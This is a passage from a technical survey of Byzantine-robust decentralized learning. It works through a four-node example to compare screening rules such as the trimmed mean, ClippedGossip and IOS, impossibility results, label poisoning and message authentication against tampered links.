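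### What is left of the injected error

For one parameter, a screened round of DGD is

$$x(k+1) = Y(k)\,x(k) - \alpha \nabla f(x(k)),$$

where $Y(k)$ is a row-stochastic matrix that gives no weight to falsified messages. The separate error term $e(k)$ has gone. The attacker can still influence which matrix $Y(k)$ applies in each round, but can no longer add a number of any chosen size.

Screening still leaves an error relative to plain averaging of true messages, but this error can't exceed the spread of the honest models, because the screened average and the plain average both lie within that spread. When mixing works, the spread is of order $\alpha$, since only the gradient steps create disagreement. The numerator in the earlier formula for the shift in the average, $\bar e/(\alpha\mu)$, therefore shrinks along with $\alpha$, and the ratio stays bounded.

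The four-node example allows a stronger statement. With $b=1$, each node drops the highest and lowest of its three incoming values and averages the middle one, $y_i(k)$, with its own. The update becomes

$$x_i(k+1) = 0.4\,x_i(k) + 0.5\,y_i(k) + 0.1\,a_i.$$

Since $y_i(k)$ is a weighted average of honest models, the new model is a weighted average of those models and the node's own reading. If training starts at 0, every model stays between 0 and 6, whatever the attacker sends.

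### The four nodes with screening

Without an attack, the four nodes settle at 2.58, 2.91, 3.09 and 3.42. They are further apart than under plain averaging because each uses only one neighbour's value, but their mean is still 3. The table shows the results when an attacker replaces every message from node 4 to node 1.

| Message received by node 1 | Plain averaging: network average | Trimmed mean: network average | Trimmed mean: node 1 |
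|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 3.00 | 2.58 |
| 1,000,000 | about 399,000 | 3.00 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 1.70 | 2.96 | 2.42 |
| −100 | −38.2 | 2.96 | 2.42 |

The value 100 has no effect in any round, because node 4 has the highest model and node 1 would have dropped node 4's true message anyway. The earlier attacks that added 4 to this message or tripled it would fail for the same reason.

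A false value of −100 still affects node 1, even though node 1 drops it. Because −100 is now the lowest value, node 3's model becomes the highest, and node 1 drops that too. The middle value it keeps is then node 2's 2.91 instead of node 3's 3.09, so node 1 ends 0.15 lower than it would have without the false value. The other three nodes don't change, because they were already dropping node 1's model as the lowest.

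Tampering with other links does more damage. If the attacker sends −100 in place of the message from node 4 to node 3, node 3 has to use node 1's low model, and the network average falls to 2.24. Smaller steps would bring the average closer to 2, the mean of the readings of nodes 1 and 3, but not below 2, so screening limits the error without eliminating it.

### Enough neighbours are not always enough

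Each of the four nodes has three neighbours, which is the $2b+1$ that the proof requires for $b=1$. An attacker can still split the network by falsifying one message to each node in every round, the most that $b=1$ allows. The attacker replaces node 3's messages to nodes 1 and 2 with −100, and node 2's messages to nodes 3 and 4 with 100.

Node 1 now receives −100, node 2's model and node 4's higher model, and keeps only node 2's. Node 2 keeps only node 1's model, and nodes 3 and 4 keep only each other's. The two pairs therefore train separately, with nodes 1 and 2 settling at 0.91 and 1.09, and nodes 3 and 4 at 4.91 and 5.09. Every update is still a weighted average of true values, and the network average is exactly 3, but no node ends near 3.

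The network must stay connected after any trimming. Sundaram and Gharesifard express this condition using *r-robust* graphs. A set of nodes is $r$-reachable if at least one node in it receives messages from $r$ or more neighbours outside the set. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of nodes with no node in common, at least one is $r$-reachable.

If a graph is $r$-robust and every node loses up to $r-1$ incoming links, some node can still reach all the others through the remaining links. The trimmed mean can in effect remove up to $2b$ of a node's incoming links, so the graph has to be $(2b+1)$-robust. For $b=1$ that means 3-robust, but the four-node network is only 2-robust. When it is split into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, every node has just two neighbours outside its own set, and 3-robustness requires at least one node to have three.

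Fang and colleagues state their condition in terms of *filtered graphs*. A filtered graph is what remains after deleting exactly $2b$ incoming links at each node, and there is one for every possible choice of deletions. The condition requires every filtered graph to have more than one source node, which is a node with a path to every other node. The four-node network has 81 filtered graphs for $b=1$. One of them keeps only the links within the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so it has no source node.

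The two conditions are equivalent for $b \ge 1$. If a graph is not $(2b+1)$-robust, it contains two disjoint sets in which no node has more than $2b$ links from outside its set. Deleting those links cuts both sets off, so no node can reach all the others. Conversely, if a graph is $(2b+1)$-robust, some node can still reach all the others after up to $2b$ incoming links are deleted from each node. This source node had at least $2b+1$ incoming links, as every node did, so it still has at least one, and the node that link comes from is also a source.

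The four nodes already have every possible link, so the network can only be helped by adding nodes, and a fifth is enough. In a fully connected network of five, the smaller of any two separate sets has at most two nodes, and each of those nodes has at least three neighbours outside the set. In general, a fully connected network needs at least $4b+1$ nodes.

The requirement is this strict because the attacker can send different values to different receivers. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for agreement under their variant of the rule when malicious nodes must broadcast one value to everyone. The four-node network meets that condition for one malicious node.

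On a $(2b+1)$-robust network, they show that the disagreement between honest nodes vanishes if the gradients are bounded and the step sizes shrink to zero. If the step sizes also sum to infinity, the models end up between the lowest and the highest local optimum. Once the models nearly agree, they cannot all stay above the highest optimum, because every local gradient would be positive there and every step would lower the highest model. The theorem covers single-parameter models and is stated for Byzantine nodes, but its proof needs only the limit on false messages per receiver, so it also applies to tampered links.

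### Several screened rounds per gradient step

RESIST works in blocks of $J$ rounds. In the first $J-1$ rounds, the nodes exchange models and apply the trimmed mean. In the last round, each node takes a gradient step without communicating. With $J=2$, each block has one screened round and one gradient step, and the update matches a version of BRIDGE with a constant step size.

Extra rounds of plain averaging can let in arbitrarily large errors, but screened rounds cannot, and they bring the honest models closer together. The product of the matrices $Y(k)$ approaches a matrix whose rows all equal the same weight vector, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$. After enough rounds, every honest node therefore holds nearly the same weighted mean of the models from the start of the block.

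In the four-node example without an attack, nodes 2 and 3 agree on the mean of the two middle models after one screened round. Nodes 1 and 4 then halve their distance from it in each further round. The weights are $c = (0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so the models of nodes 1 and 4 don't affect the value the nodes agree on. Sending −100 from node 4 to node 1 doesn't change these weights. It only affects which of the two middle models node 1 moves towards in the first round.

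For strongly convex losses and small enough steps, Fang and colleagues prove that the models approach a neighbourhood of the optimum geometrically. The weighted mean of the models ends within

$$\frac{C_0}{\mu} + O(\alpha)$$

of the optimum. Here $C_0$ is the largest gap during training between the gradient of the true average loss and the gradient under the weights that screening produces, added up over the parameters. In the example, this gap is the distance between the weighted mean of the readings and 3, so it can never exceed 3. If all nodes have the same loss, the weights don't matter and training reaches the exact optimum.

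Two further theorems drop strong convexity. The first covers losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss. Under this condition, which some non-convex losses meet, the loss itself falls geometrically to within a similar distance of its minimum. The second covers general smooth losses. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the smallest squared gradient norm seen so far falls to a level proportional to $C_0$. When all nodes draw their data from the same distribution, $C_0$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of samples per node.

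These theorems have two weak points. They assume that the models stay within a bounded region, which Fang and colleagues verify only in a restricted case. The convex-combination argument controls the averaging but not the gradient steps between the screened rounds. (The four-node example is safe, as its update shows, because its losses are simple.)

The other weak point is the size of $J$. The theorems require

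$$J > \frac{\tau n \log\bigl(2n^{3/2}(\sqrt n+1)\bigr)}{-\log(1-\beta_0^{\,\tau n})} + \tau n + 2, \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{1}{4b\,(n-2b+1)},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of filtered graphs. Five fully connected nodes with $b=1$ have 7,776 filtered graphs, and the required $J$ is then a number with more than 46,000 digits. In the experiments, twenty or fewer were enough. The theorems establish that enough screened rounds will do, but they are no guide to choosing $J$.

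### Clipping instead of discarding

Trimming can discard true but rare information. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) shows this on a "dumbbell" network, two tightly connected groups of nodes joined by a single link. A node at the end of that link receives many similar models from its own group and one different model from the other. The trimmed mean drops the different model as an outlier, even with no attacker present. When one group had only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9, each group learned only its own digits.

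ClippedGossip keeps every message but limits how far it can pull. Node $i$ computes

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\Bigl(x_i + \min\Bigl(1, \frac{\tau_i}{\|x_j - x_i\|}\Bigr)(x_j - x_i)\Bigr),$$

where $\tau_i$ is now a clipping radius. If a neighbour's model lies within $\tau_i$ of the node's own, it enters the average as usual. If it lies further away, the node moves it along the straight line towards its own model until the distance is $\tau_i$. No message can then move the average by more than $w_{ij}\tau_i$, and a true message from a distant group still pulls in the right direction.

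Errors can still build up when the clipping radius is fixed. In the four-node example with $\tau_i = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, sending 100 from node 4 to node 1 moves the network average only to 3.37, and sending a million has the same effect. But with $\alpha = 0.01$ the average climbs to 10.8, above every reading, because the clipped message adds nearly the same amount each round while the gradient's correction is ten times weaker.

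The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest nodes come to agree, and it can be zero once they agree completely. He et al. prove that, with a suitable radius, one round moves the honest average by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\,\rho$. The factor $\rho$ measures the current disagreement between honest nodes, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours. The ideal radius depends on which neighbours are honest, so in practice each node sets it from the distances to its closest neighbours.

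For non-convex losses, the average squared gradient then falls to the order of

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where $\zeta^2$ bounds the heterogeneity of the nodes' gradients and $\gamma$ measures how well the honest nodes are connected to one another. The honest nodes only have to form a connected network, which the dumbbell does. The price of sparse links appears in $\gamma$ instead, since the guarantee requires $\delta_{\max}$ to be at most of order $\gamma^2$.

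### Removing outliers one at a time

Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, also start from rules that fail without an attacker. In one of their examples, six honest nodes form two groups of three, and each node hears two nodes from its own group and two from the other. If every node takes the median of these values and its own, its own group always has the majority and the two groups never agree. (The trimmed mean with $b=1$ escapes this trap, because it keeps one value from each group.)

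Iterative outlier scissor (IOS) screens whole models instead of single parameters. A node computes the weighted average of its own model and all the models it received, then discards the received model furthest from that average. It repeats this with the remaining models until it has discarded $q$ models, where $q$ is its estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours.

Suppose node 1 in the example receives a false 100 and has to average 2.73, 2.91, 3.09 and 100. The first average is 27.2, and 100 is by far the furthest from it. Node 1 discards 100 and averages the other three values to get 2.91, whereas the true messages would have given 3.00. A false −100 would give the same result. IOS discards only $q$ messages, while the trimmed mean drops $2b$ values, so the node keeps more information from honest nodes.

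A false model can survive only if it is not much more extreme than the honest ones. Let the false models have total weight $\nu$ and all lie at the same point, a distance $D$ from the honest average. They pull the overall average $\nu D$ towards themselves and end up $(1-\nu)D$ away from it. An honest model that was a distance $r$ from the honest average is now at most $r + \nu D$ away. For the node to discard that honest model first, $D$ can be at most

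$$\frac{r}{1-2\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 1/4$, a false model that passes the screening is at most twice as far out as the most extreme honest model. The spread of the honest models therefore limits the damage, as it does with the trimmed mean.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind when $q$ is at least the true number of Byzantine neighbours and the $q$ heaviest neighbours together have less than a third of the weight. Their sufficient condition for guaranteeing agreement is much stronger. For a single Byzantine node in a fully connected network with equal weights, it holds only above roughly 9,000 nodes. This condition seems far stricter than necessary, since IOS worked well in their experiments with ten honest nodes and two Byzantine ones.

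### Do these guarantees cover tampered links?

The guarantee for the trimmed mean carries over to tampered links, but those for ClippedGossip and IOS do not directly. In their analysis of ClippedGossip, He et al. explicitly exclude tampering with messages between honest nodes, and in their analysis of IOS, Wu et al. let only Byzantine nodes send false messages. Limiting a message's influence or discarding an outlier works the same way whoever falsified the message, but the averaging weights make these two guarantees difficult to extend.

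Both analyses compare screening with an ideal round in which each honest node gives its Byzantine neighbours' weight to itself. This ideal network excludes Byzantine nodes as both senders and receivers, so with symmetric weights the remaining matrix stays doubly stochastic. But tampering may affect only one direction of a connection. If node 1 gives itself the weight of node 4's falsified messages while node 4 keeps using node 1's messages, node 1's model has a total weight of 5/4 in the network and node 4's has 3/4. With small steps, training would then settle near 2.5 instead of 3, even if node 1 recognised every false message.

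A recent method avoids this imbalance by relying on links that the attacker cannot reach. *Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks* (Liu, Tang and Mei, 2025) notes that attacks on links have been studied much less than attacks on nodes. It describes two earlier filtering methods that cover attacked links. These methods guarantee agreement within an interval set by the local optima but not, in general, at the true optimum.

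One screening method applies when the losses change over time, nodes can measure losses but not gradients, and the attacked links may change every round. Each node has some incoming links that it knows are trustworthy. For every parameter, it finds the lowest and highest values among its own model and the models that arrived over trusted links. It accepts a message from any other link only if every parameter in the message lies within its range. The method needs no attack budget, so the attacker may falsify every message on the untrusted links.

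The nodes also correct the unequal weights that screening creates. Each receiver tells its trusted senders, over a protected channel, how much weight it gave them, and the senders use these numbers to rescale their influence. The method can then aim to minimize the original, equally weighted sum of the losses. Liu and colleagues prove that the average excess loss per round, compared with the best model for each round, goes to zero if the optimum doesn't move too much over time.

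The assumptions are demanding, since the trusted links, combined over some fixed number of rounds, must connect the whole network in both directions. The algorithm replaces every accepted message from an untrusted link with a weighted average of models that arrived over trusted links. Untrusted messages can therefore change the weights, but every model in the average arrives over a link the attacker cannot tamper with.

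## What does screening cost, and what can it not do?

Screening rules such as the trimmed mean keep each model within the range of the true values, but that range can include wrong answers. Part of the remaining error depends on the rule, and Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the rest is unavoidable with any training method.

### An exact method can be steered anywhere

Their Theorem 4.4 applies to any method that finds the exact optimum whenever all nodes are honest and the local losses are convex with bounded gradients. Under such a method, a single adversarial node can bring all nodes to any value and cannot be detected.

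The proof is short. Let $\hat{x}$ be the value that the adversary, node $n$, wants the others to reach. It picks a convex loss $\tilde f_n$ whose gradient at $\hat{x}$ cancels the gradients of all the other nodes:

$$\nabla \tilde f_n(\hat{x}) = -\sum_{i<n} \nabla f_i(\hat{x}).$$

With $\tilde f_n$ in place of $f_n$, the average loss has its minimum at $\hat{x}$. Node $n$ follows the method but uses $\tilde f_n$ as its loss. An honest node could have had this loss, so the other nodes receive exactly the messages they would receive in an honest network. Since the method is exact in honest networks, it ends at $\hat{x}$.

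In the four-node example, node 4 would act as if its reading were 394 instead of 6, which would bring the mean of the four readings (0, 2, 4 and 394) to 100. Node 4 would look like a sensor with an unusual reading, unlike an adversary that repeats one number forever.

The result depends on how much the losses may vary. If the nodes knew that no sensor can read above 10, node 4 could raise the average to 4 at most. If all losses had the form $|x-a_i|$, the optimum would be a median, and with honest readings of 0, 2 and 4 it would stay between 0 and 4 whatever node 4 claimed. Sundaram and Gharesifard point out that in the extreme case where all possible losses have the same minimum, each node can find it alone, however many adversaries there are.

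The proof needs a participant that tells everyone the same lie throughout training. An attacker on the links can do this by controlling all of node 4's outgoing links, which takes only one false message per receiver, so it stays within $b=1$. The attacker reads what the others send to node 4, works out how a node with a reading of 394 would respond, and sends that response to nodes 1, 2 and 3. An exact method then takes these three nodes to 100. The theorem doesn't determine where node 4 ends up, because node 4 is honest and knows what it really sent. Under plain DGD with small steps, it would follow its neighbours to 100, but another method might let it detect that they are reacting to messages it never sent.

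The argument doesn't hold if the attacker controls only the link from node 4 to node 1. Nodes 2 and 3 still receive node 4's true messages and could forward them, so node 1 would have two true copies and one false one. Exact training is therefore possible in principle when the attacker is limited to a single fixed link. It would be harder if the attacker could move to the links that carry the copies.

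### Safe methods have to ignore some true data

Sundaram and Gharesifard also prove that a safe method cannot always find the optimum, even when every node is honest. A method is safe if the honest nodes always agree on a value between their lowest and highest local optimum, even if each of them has up to $b$ adversarial neighbours. Suppose that five fully connected sensors are all honest, four of them read 0 and the fifth reads 10. The optimum is 2. If the fifth sensor were instead adversarial and only acted as if it read 10, a safe method would have to end at 0, because every honest reading is 0. The other four sensors receive the same messages in both cases, so the method ends at 0 in the honest case too.

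The trimmed mean with $b=1$ has this drawback even without an attack. Nodes 1 to 4 drop the fifth node's model because it is the highest, so they settle at 0 and the fifth node's reading has no influence on them. The fifth node settles at 1.3 when $\alpha = 0.1$, and closer to 0 with smaller steps.

For larger networks, let $T$ be the largest set of nodes such that no node outside it has more than $b$ neighbours in it. If the nodes in $T$ have one optimum and all the others have another, a safe method can miss the true optimum by the distance between the two, multiplied by $T$'s share of the network. This share can be large even for $b=1$. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's example, three quarters of the nodes form a fully connected core, and each outer node is linked to three core nodes that no other outer node is linked to. If the core's optimum is 0 and the outer nodes' optimum is 8, a safe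 method returns 0 instead of 2. Sundaram and Gharesifard also prove that finding the size of $T$ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large network.

This limit also applies to links. An attacker who falsifies all messages leaving $T$ stays within the budget of $b$ per receiver, and the nodes outside $T$ cannot distinguish the two cases.

### How unequal weights become a lasting error

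In the five-sensor example, screening gives the nodes the weights $c = (\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$ instead of $\tfrac15$ each. The nodes then minimise $\sum_i c_i f_i$ instead of the average loss $f$. Fang and colleagues compare the two gradients in their analysis of RESIST, and the difference can be written as

$$\nabla f(x) - \sum_i c_i \nabla f_i(x) = \sum_i \Bigl(\frac1n - c_i\Bigr)\bigl(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\bigr).$$

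Each term on the right multiplies the error in a node's weight by the difference between that node's gradient and the average gradient. The sum is zero if all the weights are equal or all the gradients are equal. Otherwise, training generally stops at a point where the gradient of the average loss is not zero. More rounds or smaller steps don't remove this error, because the nodes have converged to the minimum of a different function. For the five sensors, the sum is $-2$ at every $x$, which matches the distance from 0 to the optimum at 2.

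Fang and colleagues bound the combined size of these differences over all parameters by $2d(n-1)$ times the largest difference between any two nodes' gradients, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For the five sensors this bound is 80, forty times the actual value. The bound shows that the error disappears as the local losses become alike, but for a neural network with millions of parameters it would be far too large to predict the error.

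RESIST's guarantee is exact only when the nodes' losses are identical, and in that case each node could find the optimum by training alone.

Some rules keep the weights more even than others. Wu and colleagues show that many screening rules act like an average whose weights are not doubly stochastic, which enlarges the final error. They recommend rules whose output stays close to some doubly stochastic average of the honest models, and they designed IOS to do this. In a test with ten honest nodes and two Byzantine nodes that flipped the signs of their messages, where the nodes' data differed, IOS reached the highest accuracy. Three rules that work well with a central server did poorly: the median of each parameter, the geometric median, and Krum, which picks the single model closest to most of the others.

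Better weights don't help with the five sensors, though, because a rule that counts the fifth reading when it is true also counts it when it is false.

### How much of the gain from pooling survives

The outlook is better when all nodes draw their data from the same population, because their losses then differ only by chance. Suppose that each of $n$ nodes has $N$ samples. A node that trains alone has a statistical error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, while training on all the data in one place would reduce it to order $1/\sqrt{nN}$. For RESIST with strongly convex losses, Fang and colleagues prove a rate of

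$$\frac{\|c\|}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \frac1n \le \|c\|^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 \le 1,$$

plus a term proportional to the step size. RESIST's rate therefore lies between the other two.

A simple calculation explains the factor $\|c\|$. If the nodes' estimates are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2/N$, then their mean with weights $c$ has variance $\sigma^2\|c\|^2/N$. An equally weighted mean over $1/\|c\|^2$ nodes would have the same variance. After repeated screening without an attack, the four nodes had weights $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so their result is only as accurate as that of a two-node network. The actual proof is harder because the weights depend on the data and the attacker can influence them.

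Fang and colleagues can't predict where in the range $\|c\|$ will lie, because that depends on the attack. For 50 nodes, pooling reduces the error by a factor of about seven at best and not at all at worst, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that screened training beats training alone. In practice, screened training often does better, as in Yang and Bajwa's tests.

Larger samples also reduce the bias from unequal weights, because they make the local losses more alike. But if the nodes draw from different populations, more data doesn't help. If the four sensors each measured 0 a thousand times and the fifth measured 10 a thousand times, the trimmed mean would still lead to 0. Fang and colleagues' statistical guarantees don't cover this case.

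### How many attackers a sparse network can withstand

In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) ask how many Byzantine neighbours any method can tolerate. They use the algebraic connectivity $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, to measure how well the honest nodes are connected. $\lambda_2$ is small when few links join two large parts of a network. They call a method robust if applying it once reduces the honest models' average squared distance from their initial mean.

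Their Theorem 3.5 says that no method can guarantee this if all it knows is that each honest node has at most $b$ Byzantine neighbours and that

$$\lambda_2 \le 2b.$$

For every method, some network with these properties makes it fail, however many honest neighbours each node has.

Two groups of honest nodes, each fully connected internally, show why. Let each node have $k$ honest neighbours in the other group, where $k$ is at most half the size of a group, and also $k$ Byzantine neighbours. The honest subgraph then has $\lambda_2 = 2k$, exactly at the limit. Suppose one group's models are at 0 and the other's at 1. A node at 0 receives 1 from its $k$ neighbours in the other group, and its Byzantine neighbours can send −1. It would receive the same messages if the other group were at −1 and the Byzantine nodes sent 1. The node can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't rule out that a move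 that helps in one will do harm in the other. Larger groups wouldn't change this, since every member faces the same ambiguity.

In a fully connected network, $\lambda_2$ equals the number of honest nodes, and the limit becomes the classical requirement that fewer than a third of all nodes be Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical rule, which clips each difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own to the $2b$-th largest such distance. They prove that it works if $4b < \lambda_2$, which allows just under a fifth of the nodes to be Byzantine in a fully connected network. Clipping could reach the theoretical limit if each node knew which neighbours were honest, but it is an open question whether a practical rule can. The limit does not mean that every method fails on every network beyond it, and Gaucher and colleagues point out that guarantees based on other properties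 of a network might tolerate more attackers in particular cases.

Tampered links are harder to withstand than Byzantine nodes in one respect, because a false message replaces a true one instead of adding to the true ones. In the two-group network, a node with $2b$ links to the other group may receive $b$ reports of 1 and $b$ reports of −1, even with no Byzantine nodes. The four fully connected nodes are in this position when $b=1$, since each node has two links to the other pair. No rule can be robust in Gaucher and colleagues' sense on that network, so the earlier attack that split the nodes into two pairs was not only due to a weakness of the trimmed mean.

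Even below the limit, each screened round may shift the honest average slightly, and these shifts add up over several rounds. They stay finite because each one is limited by the remaining disagreement, which shrinks. For their practical rule, with $s = 4b/\lambda_2$, Gaucher and colleagues bound the total squared shift by

$$\frac{4s}{\gamma(1-s)^2}$$

times the initial variance of the honest models, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the smallest to the largest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian. With 50 fully connected honest nodes and one Byzantine node, the average could move by up to 0.6 standard deviations. With the same $s$ but $\gamma = 0.1$, as in a sparser network, the bound is 1.9 standard deviations. Repeated rounds can therefore leave the honest nodes in close agreement but further from their initial mean than they were, on average, at the start.

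During training, the gradient steps keep creating new disagreement between the nodes, so an error proportional to the heterogeneity of their gradients remains. But Gaucher and colleagues' bound on this error is smaller with many screened rounds per gradient step than with one, which is consistent with the RESIST experiments.

### Falsifications within the honest range

An attacker doesn't need extreme values to exploit this remaining error. In the four-node example with the trimmed mean, suppose the attacker replaces node 4's message to node 3 with a copy of node 1's message. Node 3 then receives node 1's model, the lowest, twice and node 2's model once, so it keeps node 1's value as the middle of the three. The network average falls from 3 to 2.24, as it did when the attacker sent −100 on that link. A check on the size of the message wouldn't catch this, because an honest node sent the same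 value. Plain averaging does better against this attack, ending at 2.66.

An adversary can also keep training from ever settling by sending values close to those of honest nodes. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe five fully connected nodes that use their variant of the trimmed mean with $b=1$ and shrinking steps. Three nodes have their optimum at 0, the fourth has it at 9, and the fifth is adversarial. While the adversary sends the same value as the first three nodes, they discard the fourth node's value as too high, and all honest nodes drift towards 0. The adversary then sends a value above the fourth node's. The others now discard that value and keep the fourth node's, so they drift upwards. If each node gives equal weight to the values it keeps, they head for about 2.45. When they get close, the adversary switches back to sending the first three nodes' value.

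The honest nodes nearly agree throughout and stay between 0 and 9, but they oscillate forever. If the steps shrink like $1/k$, each swing takes longer than the one before, so a finite run may show only a few. An attacker who controls all the outgoing links of an honest fifth node could cause the same oscillation in the other four.

Gaucher and colleagues also design an attack for sparse networks. Its false messages differ only slightly from the receiver's own model, so they get past the screening rules. An older attack, Dissensus, increases the disagreement between neighbours in the next round. The new attack pushes apart the models in the two parts of the network with the weakest connection between them, because mixing removes that disagreement most slowly.

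### When plain averaging is the better choice

The case for omitting screening is strongest when training data are mislabelled. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) study nodes that follow the algorithm but have wrong training labels. The goal is to find the best model for the nodes with clean labels.

They assume that the average loss has a lower bound and that all gradients, including those of the poisoned nodes, change at a limited rate. They also assume that, at any model, each clean node's gradient is within $\xi$ of the average clean gradient and each poisoned node's gradient is within $A$ of it. Earlier work had shown that for softmax regression, a linear classifier, $A$ is finite and is of the same order as $\xi$ when the nodes' data differ strongly.

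Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned nodes in the whole network, $g$ the clean nodes' average gradient and $\tilde g$ the poisoned nodes' average gradient. When all nodes have nearly the same model, the gradient averaged over the whole network is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + \delta\,\tilde g = g + \delta\,(\tilde g - g),$$

which is at most $\delta A$ away from the clean gradient. With doubly stochastic weights, the network average follows this combined gradient whatever the shape of the network. Peng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the clean loss, averaged over a long enough run, falls to order $\delta^2A^2$. The step size drops out because it multiplies the false gradients and the true ones alike. If node 4 in the example recorded its reading as 0 instead of 6, the average would end at 1.5 instead of the clean nodes' 2, with any workable step.

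Screening depends on $\delta_{\max}$, the largest share of poisoned models among those that any clean node receives, counting its own. Peng and colleagues consider rules that return the majority's value whenever a strict majority of the inputs are identical. The trimmed mean and IOS do this, but clipping rules do not. When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, any rule that returns the majority's value in this way has a worst-case error of at least order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, compared with $\delta^2\xi^2$ for plain averaging. Plain averaging then has the smaller worst-case error, up to constant factors, if poisoned nodes are more common in some neighbourhood than in the network as a whole.

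The guarantee for screening also requires the clean nodes to be well connected among themselves. Plain averaging works even if two parts of the network are connected only through a poisoned node, since that node still passes information between them.

The main experiments used ten nodes, one of which had reversed labels (a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8, and so on). The nodes trained a linear classifier on MNIST and a larger neural network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

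| Network | Clean nodes | Similar data on all nodes | Different classes on each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ("two-castle") | $\delta_{\max} = 1/9$ | all rules did well | plain averaging among the best |
| Line | split in two by the poisoned node | all rules did well | plain averaging best |
| Fan | connected only in a line, $\delta_{\max} = 1/3$ | screening better, e.g. IOS | plain averaging best |

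When the nodes' data differed moderately, IOS and a related rule did best on the dense network, so plain averaging wins only when the data differ strongly. The dense network is also a weak test of the theorem, because with $\delta = 1/10$ and $\delta_{\max} = 1/9$ the predicted errors differ by a factor of only 1.2, which the unknown constants could easily outweigh. On the fan network the factor is about 11, and the trimmed mean and IOS lost a lot of accuracy when each node had different classes.

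None of this makes plain averaging safe on tampered links. Adding $\zeta$ to a message with weight $w$ changes the receiver's model as much as an error of $w\zeta/\alpha$ in its gradient would. For the constant offset of 4 on a link with weight $1/4$, the equivalent gradient error is 10 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 when $\alpha = 0.01$. The attacker can make $\zeta$ as large as they like, so no fixed $A$ covers every attack. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail if attackers can send arbitrary models. Their theorem uses a step of $1/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ rounds, so longer runs use smaller steps. Smaller steps bring the result closer to the theorem's limit when labels are wrong, but they increase the error when a link adds a constant offset.

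## Can message authentication or attack detection replace screening?

Screening accepts or rejects a message based on its value, so it discards some true messages and can keep false ones. Message authentication checks whether the received message matches the one sent. Where it works, an altered message never enters the average, however plausible its value.

### How a receiver recognises an altered message

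With a message authentication code, two neighbours $i$ and $j$ share a secret key $K_{ij}$. When node $j$ sends its model in round $k$, it computes a short tag from the key and the message,

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_{ij}}\bigl(j,\ i,\ k,\ x_j(k)\bigr),$$

and sends the tag along. Node $i$ repeats the computation on what it received and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can change the model but can't compute a matching tag. Guessing a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in $3\times10^{38}$ attempts. Such a tag takes up 16 bytes, compared with about 4 million bytes for a model with a million parameters.

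A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The sender signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Node 2 could therefore forward node 4's signed model to node 1, which could verify the signature without trusting node 2. A tag made with a shared key can't prove to a third node who made it, because either holder of the key could have.

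The tag has to cover the sender, the receiver and the round number because an attacker can also misuse genuine messages. Suppose the four nodes start at 0. The attacker records node 4's first message to node 1 and delivers it again in every later round. If the tag covered only the model, node 1 would accept every copy, and the network average would end at 1.70 instead of 3. Including the sender in the tag stops the earlier attack, in which node 3 received a copy of node 1's model under node 4's name.

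Message authentication depends on the nodes having the right keys. If an attacker already controls a link when two nodes first exchange keys over it, the attacker can give each node a false key and go on altering messages unnoticed. Someone therefore has to install the keys in advance, or an authority that all nodes trust has to vouch for the keys.

He and colleagues consider such an infrastructure unrealistic on general networks, because every node would need a unique identity known to all the others. They also call signatures very inefficient, because the communication required grows with the square of the number of nodes. These requirements arise when the whole network has to agree on what each node sent. If nodes only check their neighbours' messages, each connection needs one shared key, so the four-node network needs six.

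Fang and colleagues rule out two earlier defences that use private keys or secret sharing, because they don't suit networks without secure links. That objection would be too strong against authentication in general, which is meant to protect messages on insecure links and needs a secure channel only to set up the keys.

### A valid signature on a false value

Authentication doesn't help if the attacker controls the sender. Malware on node 4 can use node 4's key to sign the value 100 in every round, and all its neighbours will accept the messages. Node 4 is then a Byzantine node, and plain averaging fails as before.

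Signatures help against a node that sends different values to different neighbours. If two receivers compare messages and find that node 4 signed two different models for the same round, they have proof of misbehaviour. A node that sends the same false values to every neighbour leaves no such proof. In the earlier example, where node 4 acts like a sensor with a reading of 394, every message would carry a valid signature.

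A key also doesn't show how many participants control a set of identities. As He and colleagues point out, one participant can create any number of fake nodes, which is called a Sybil attack. In an open network, each fake node could have its own valid key.

### What happens to the weight of a rejected message

When a node rejects a message, its average is missing a term. Suppose an attacker alters every message from node 4 to node 1, and node 1 rejects them all. The result depends on what node 1 does with the weight of $1/4$ it had given node 4.

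| Treatment of the missing message | Final network average |
|---|---|
| Node 1 leaves it out without adjusting the weights | 1.70 |
| Node 1 adds its weight to its own model | 2.56 |
| Node 1 gives its own model and the other two 1/3 each | 2.75 |
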